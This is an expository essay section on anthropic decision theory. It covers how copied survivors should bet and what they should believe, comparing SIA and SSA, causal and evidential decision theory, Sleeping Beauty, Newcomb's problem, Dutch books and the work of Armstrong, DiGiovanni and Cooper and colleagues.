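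An experimenter could produce an even more impressive survivor without quantum coins by making ten copies of you, having each guess a different value for the tenth digit of pi, and keeping the one that is right. The survivor would be certain of the digit. But the experimenter has to calculate it to know which copies to delete, so you could learn it more easily by asking the experimenter.

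## How should filtered copies bet and act?

The experimenter now offers every survivor in the running case a ticket that pays $1 if C is true. On average, there will be 20 survivors if C is true and 5 if it is false. They all began as the same mind and face the same offer, so we assume that at any given price either all of them buy or none do. The most a survivor should pay then depends on what the survivors want.

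Suppose they want to win as much as possible in total. If the price is *x*, their expected total, calculated before the copying, is:

1/2 × 20 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × 5 × *x* = 10 − 12.5*x*

They break even at a price of $0.80.

Suppose instead that they care about the average winnings per survivor in worlds that have survivors. The average is 1 − *x* if C is true and −*x* if C is false, regardless of how many survivors there are. At least one copy is almost certain to survive if C is true, and the chance of this is 99.3% if C is false. The break-even price is therefore 1 ÷ 1.993, or about $0.502.

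These prices match the rival credences in C. A survivor's credence is 0.80 under SIA. Under SSA, it is also 0.80 if the survivor counts all the copies, but 0.502 if it counts only survivors. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, finds the same match in the Sleeping Beauty problem. At each waking, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total, she should pay up to 67p, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average per waking, she should pay up to 50p, as a halfer would.

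Armstrong also points out that an average depends on whose winnings it includes, much as SSA depends on the reference class. If the survivors average over themselves and 1,000 outsiders without tickets, their break-even price rises to $0.80. It is also $0.80 if they include the deleted copies, who win nothing.

A copy that cares only about its own winnings can still arrive at $0.80. Before copy 380 hears its argument, it can decide what it would pay for a ticket if it survived. It has a 2% chance of surviving to buy one if C is true and a 0.5% chance if C is false, so it breaks even at $0.80. If the experimenter keeps only one persuaded copy, chosen at random, total and average winnings are the same, and the break-even price is $0.502 for both.

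### Scoring beliefs instead of bets

The same choice between totals and averages comes up if we score credences for accuracy, so it remains even if money is irrelevant to what a survivor should believe. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.80 in C scores 0.04 if C is true and 0.64 if C is false. The table gives the expected scores in the running case.

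| | Every survivor has credence 0.80 | Every survivor has credence 0.502 |
|---|---|---|
| Total inaccuracy | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Average inaccuracy per survivor | 0.34 | 0.25 |

No other credence gives a lower total than 0.80 or a lower average than 0.502. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Kierland and Monton find that a credence of 1/3 in heads minimises the expected total and 1/2 minimises the expected average. The Alignment Forum post *Sleeping Beauty* extends this result from the Brier score to all *strictly proper* scoring rules, under which reporting your actual credence always gives you the best expected score.

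Kierland and Monton think Beauty may minimise either her expected total inaccuracy or her expected average inaccuracy, because both wakings are hers. But if a coin toss decides whether God duplicates her, they say she should minimise the average and give heads 1/2, because she shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to improve somebody else's. She might still have a moral reason to prefer 1/3 if each person will suffer pain in proportion to their inaccuracy, because that credence minimises the expected total pain.

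The reason given for averaging doesn't support 0.502 in the running case. God's duplicate exists only if the coin lands tails, but all 1,000 copies exist whether or not C is true, so a survivor that cares only about its own accuracy should still have a credence of 0.80.

In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes argues that Beauty should average even when both wakings are hers. On this view, what you should believe now can't depend on which earlier or later people count as you. Beauty should therefore care only about how accurate her present belief is, and she can best estimate that by averaging over the wakings that might be this one. But a survivor that remembers argument 380 can only be the copy that heard it, so the average includes no other copies and its credence in C should be 0.80. The method gives 0.502 only if the experimenter has erased the survivors' memories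 of their arguments.

### Counting the copies twice

We assumed that the survivors all make the same choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether one survivor should take this into account, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque one. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one, and the predictor put the million in only if it predicted that you would take only the opaque box. On *causal decision theory*, you should choose the action with the best expected effects, which is taking both boxes, since you can't change what is in them. On *evidential decision theory*, you should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, which is taking only the opaque box, since people who do so usually find a million dollars.

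A survivor that buys a ticket doesn't cause the others to buy one, but its purchase is excellent evidence that they will. A causal agent ignores the other tickets and pays up to its own credence in C. An evidential agent that wants the largest total includes them. Suppose its credence in C is 0.80. It expects about 21 buyers if C is true, namely itself and 2% of the other 999 copies, and about 6 if C is false. It breaks even when:

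0.80 × 21 × (1 − *x*) = 0.20 × 6 × *x*

This gives a price of $0.93, which is too high. If every survivor pays $0.90, the formula at the start of this section gives an expected loss of $1.25 per experiment. The agent has used the larger number of survivors twice, first to raise its credence in C and then to multiply its winnings.

The table shows the most that each kind of agent will pay if it wants the largest total.

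| | Credence in C of 0.80 | Credence in C of 0.502 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | $0.80 | $0.502 |
| Evidential agent | $0.93 | $0.80 |

Two of the four combinations give the best price. Armstrong observes that an evidential agent using SSA generally acts like a causal agent using SIA. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, concludes from similar results that causal decision theorists should favour the thirder's approach and evidential decision theorists the halfer's.

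Double counting can also happen when the number of copies is fixed. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) discusses an example from Paul Christiano. You think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time displays "true". You should now be 99% confident, so it seems you should accept odds of at most 99 to 1. But suppose the universe contains many copies of you, all checking the same statement on calculators that make independent errors. If the statement is true, 99 times as many copies see "true" and make your bet as would if it were false. An evidential agent that updates on the calculator's answer and cares about the copies' total winnings will therefore accept odds of up to 99 × 99, or 9,801, to 1.

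### Choosing one policy for every copy

In Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory*, the agent avoids double counting by not assigning credences to which copy it is. It uses only its own aims, the probabilities an outsider would give to each possible world, and what it knows about which agents will make the same choice.

The theory's main principle is that an agent can commit its later selves to a plan, as long as they remember the plan and share the agent's preferences. Before the copying, an original that wants the largest total would plan for its copies to buy at any price below $0.80. Armstrong adds that a problem's history makes no difference if the agents, options and payoffs are the same, so copies that never had an original should act as if they had.

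Armstrong extends anthropic decision theory to agents that aren't identical. A *linking* is a restriction on which combinations of choices two agents can make, and it is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, two similar reasoners who believe they will choose alike will do so. The belief that they will choose differently isn't self-confirming, because they would reason from it in the same way and make the same choice. Agents that follow the theory accept self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same. Suppose two Beauties each have a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to pay an extra 5p. They can count on choosing alike at prices below 67p or above 72p, but not in between.

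Under the theory, a presumptuous philosopher who cares about the total winnings of all his copies can also reasonably bet at enormous odds that the universe is the larger one, because if he is right, an enormous number of copies win. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, but by his own classification this is true only of a "psychologically" selfish one, who values whichever of himself and his duplicate exists when there is only one, and bets as SSA would suggest. A "physically" selfish philosopher gives no value to a world in which only his duplicate exists. He bets as SIA would suggest, and so is as presumptuous as ever.

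Armstrong explains the doomsday argument as a quirk of caring about average welfare. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, and that survival would mean 1,000 times as many people in total. Someone who wants to maximise average welfare can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. The coin coupon is worth about 500 times as much to them, because it can pay out if humanity dies out, when the £1 is averaged over far fewer people. They can prefer it without thinking extinction is any more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests.

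Armstrong's theory is a version of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, argued in 2010 that we shouldn't use probabilities to express uncertainty about which copy we are. Instead, Dai suggested that you consider yourself to be all of your copies at once and choose for all of them, giving more weight to those whose choices matter more to you. If you have copies in computer simulations as well as one in ordinary reality, Dai thought in 2010 that you could reasonably act mostly as if the ordinary copy were the only one, because its choices might have the most important effects. Fifteen years later, Dai gave the two kinds of copy about equal importance.

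On Dai's approach, a survivor can still give C a probability of 1/2, as the original did, because C is a claim about the world. Its choice is made for about 20 copies if C is true and 5 if C is false, so it will pay up to $0.80. This doesn't require a probability of being copy 380, but it leaves open how confident the survivor should now be in C.

### In defence of updating

DiGiovanni defends agents that combine evidential decision theory with SIA, or with SSA and a wide reference class. Critics say such agents can be led into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. DiGiovanni gives a version based on Briggs's work, which we illustrate with round numbers. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 if the coin lands heads and loses $14 if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

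The Sunday bet has an expected value of $1.50. When Beauty wakes, her credence in heads under SIA is 1/3. As an evidential agent who cares about both wakings, she expects to win $6 twice if the coin landed tails. She therefore values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or $1.67, and accepts it. But the two bets together lose her $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (−$14 + $12).

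DiGiovanni replies that Beauty's best choice depends on whether she can bind herself in advance. If she can, she will see on Sunday that the bets together would lose her money, and she will commit to taking only the first. If she can't, then when she wakes she can only accept or refuse the bet in front of her, rather than choose a plan for all the bets. Given her beliefs, that bet is a good one whether or not she took the earlier one.

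DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs to suit a decision theory. Someone unsure whether evidential decision theory is correct would have to adjust how far they update to match their uncertainty. A selfish person and an altruist with the same evidence might also need different beliefs about the world. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject where this would make sense.

Refusing to update can also lose money, as in one of DiGiovanni's examples. God tosses a fair coin in front of ten people. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails they all do. Anyone in a red jacket can then take a bet that, in our version, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who gets a jacket but doesn't update still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so if she cares only about her own money, she values the bet at $2 and accepts it. But before the toss, she would have expected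 to lose money by planning to accept it if she got a jacket, because she had only a 5% chance of winning $5 and a 50% chance of losing $1. If she updates on having a jacket, her credence in heads falls to 1/11 and she refuses the bet.

A commenter compares DiGiovanni's position to a recipe for purple paint in which you can add the red before or after the blue, but not both. DiGiovanni answers that SIA and evidential decision theory aren't two ways of doing the same thing, because SIA is a rule about belief and evidential decision theory is a rule about action. This is true, but an agent that uses both and cares about the total will still count the copies twice.

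Dai raises a different objection in the comments. Agents who expect to regret updating have a reason to rewrite themselves so that they won't update. Eventually most agents would be updateless, and it seems strange that almost nobody would update if updating were correct. DiGiovanni doesn't find this strange, because those agents don't update only as a result of their predecessors binding them not to, and DiGiovanni isn't bound in that way.

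In the running case, an original that wants the largest total can give its copies instructions, and DiGiovanni should agree that it ought to tell them to pay no more than $0.80. Without instructions, an evidential survivor with a credence of 0.80 would pay up to $0.93, but only if there is a single experiment. Suppose the experimenter instead runs 100 experiments on unrelated claims, and the survivors of all 100 choose alike. At a price of $0.90, a survivor expects the buyers in its own experiment to gain about $0.60 in total and the buyers in each of the other 99 to lose about $1.25, so it refuses to buy.

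### Can a causal agent follow the best policy?

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether the right self-locating beliefs would lead a causal agent to the policy it would have chosen in advance. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works out what you will do by simulating you, and you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If you are the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put the million in it. If you are the real person, taking only the opaque box costs you the $1,000 in the clear one. Taking only the opaque box is therefore worth $499,500 more on average than taking both, even to a causal agent.

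Cooper and colleagues build on a result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997 for problems in which every agent is an exact copy. Suppose a causal agent divides its credence among the positions it might be in according to how many copies it expects in each, as a thirder does. Then the best advance policy is always *ratifiable*, meaning that if the agent expects to follow it everywhere, it can't do better by changing a single choice. In the running case, this agent has a credence of 0.80 in C and pays up to $0.80 for a ticket.

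But bad policies can be ratifiable too. Suppose each survivor can pay $1 to press a button, and each will get $10 if they all press. A causal agent that expects the other survivors not to press won't press either, although they would all be better off if everyone pressed.

Cooper and colleagues then consider agents that are similar to you but not exact copies. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and Dorothea is safe only if Theodora stays silent both times. Dorothea thinks the more likely she is to stay silent, the more likely Theodora is to do the same, though not in direct proportion. In one version, Theodora behaves as if, each time she decides, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did and otherwise did the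 opposite.

There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has a credence of 1/7 that she is the real one. Her best policy, staying silent with a probability of about 88%, is ratifiable. Always testifying is also ratifiable, and so is her worst policy, staying silent with a probability of about 36%.

Whether this method works in general depends on how the other agents' behaviour varies with yours:

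- If a small change in your policy always has a smooth effect on theirs (mathematically, if the relationship is differentiable), a generalised version of the thirder's rule makes the best advance policy ratifiable.
- If the relationship is continuous but not smooth, you can approximate it with more and more simulations. Some sequence of ratifiable policies in the approximations then gets closer and closer to the best policies in the real problem.
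- If the relationship has jumps, there is at least one problem in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable. A jump would occur if, for example, a predictor filled the box only for people who were *certain* to leave the clear one.

A theory counts as reasonable here if it requires you to give some credence to being each exact copy of you that has a chance of existing, and to think that your choice would affect what that copy does. It must also require you to give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. Cooper and colleagues also assume that agents who choose at random do so independently each time, and they show that their results can fail without this assumption.

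### Do good bets show what to believe?

Dorothea's credence of 1/7 that she is real helps her choose well, but it isn't a good estimate, since Theodora may never have simulated anyone. If we describe Theodora as running a fourth simulation each time and ignoring the result, Dorothea's credence falls to 1/9 but the same policies are ratifiable, so we can't tell from her choices which credence is correct.

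The price at which a survivor will buy a ticket also isn't enough to determine its credence in C. If it buys at $0.79 and refuses at $0.81, it might be a causal agent with a credence of 0.80 or an evidential agent with a credence of 0.502. Armstrong argues that Dutch books can't decide between SIA and SSA either, because Dutch book arguments assume something about how much each copy cares about the others. He considers this a strong reason to think that ordinary probability is the wrong tool for such problems. That conclusion is too strong for the running case, because a survivor can update on its own history without deciding how much it cares about the other copies.

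If the original only wants its copies to bet well, it can avoid the question by leaving them a note to pay no more than $0.80. Copies that follow the note will get the best expected total even if they disagree about how likely C is.
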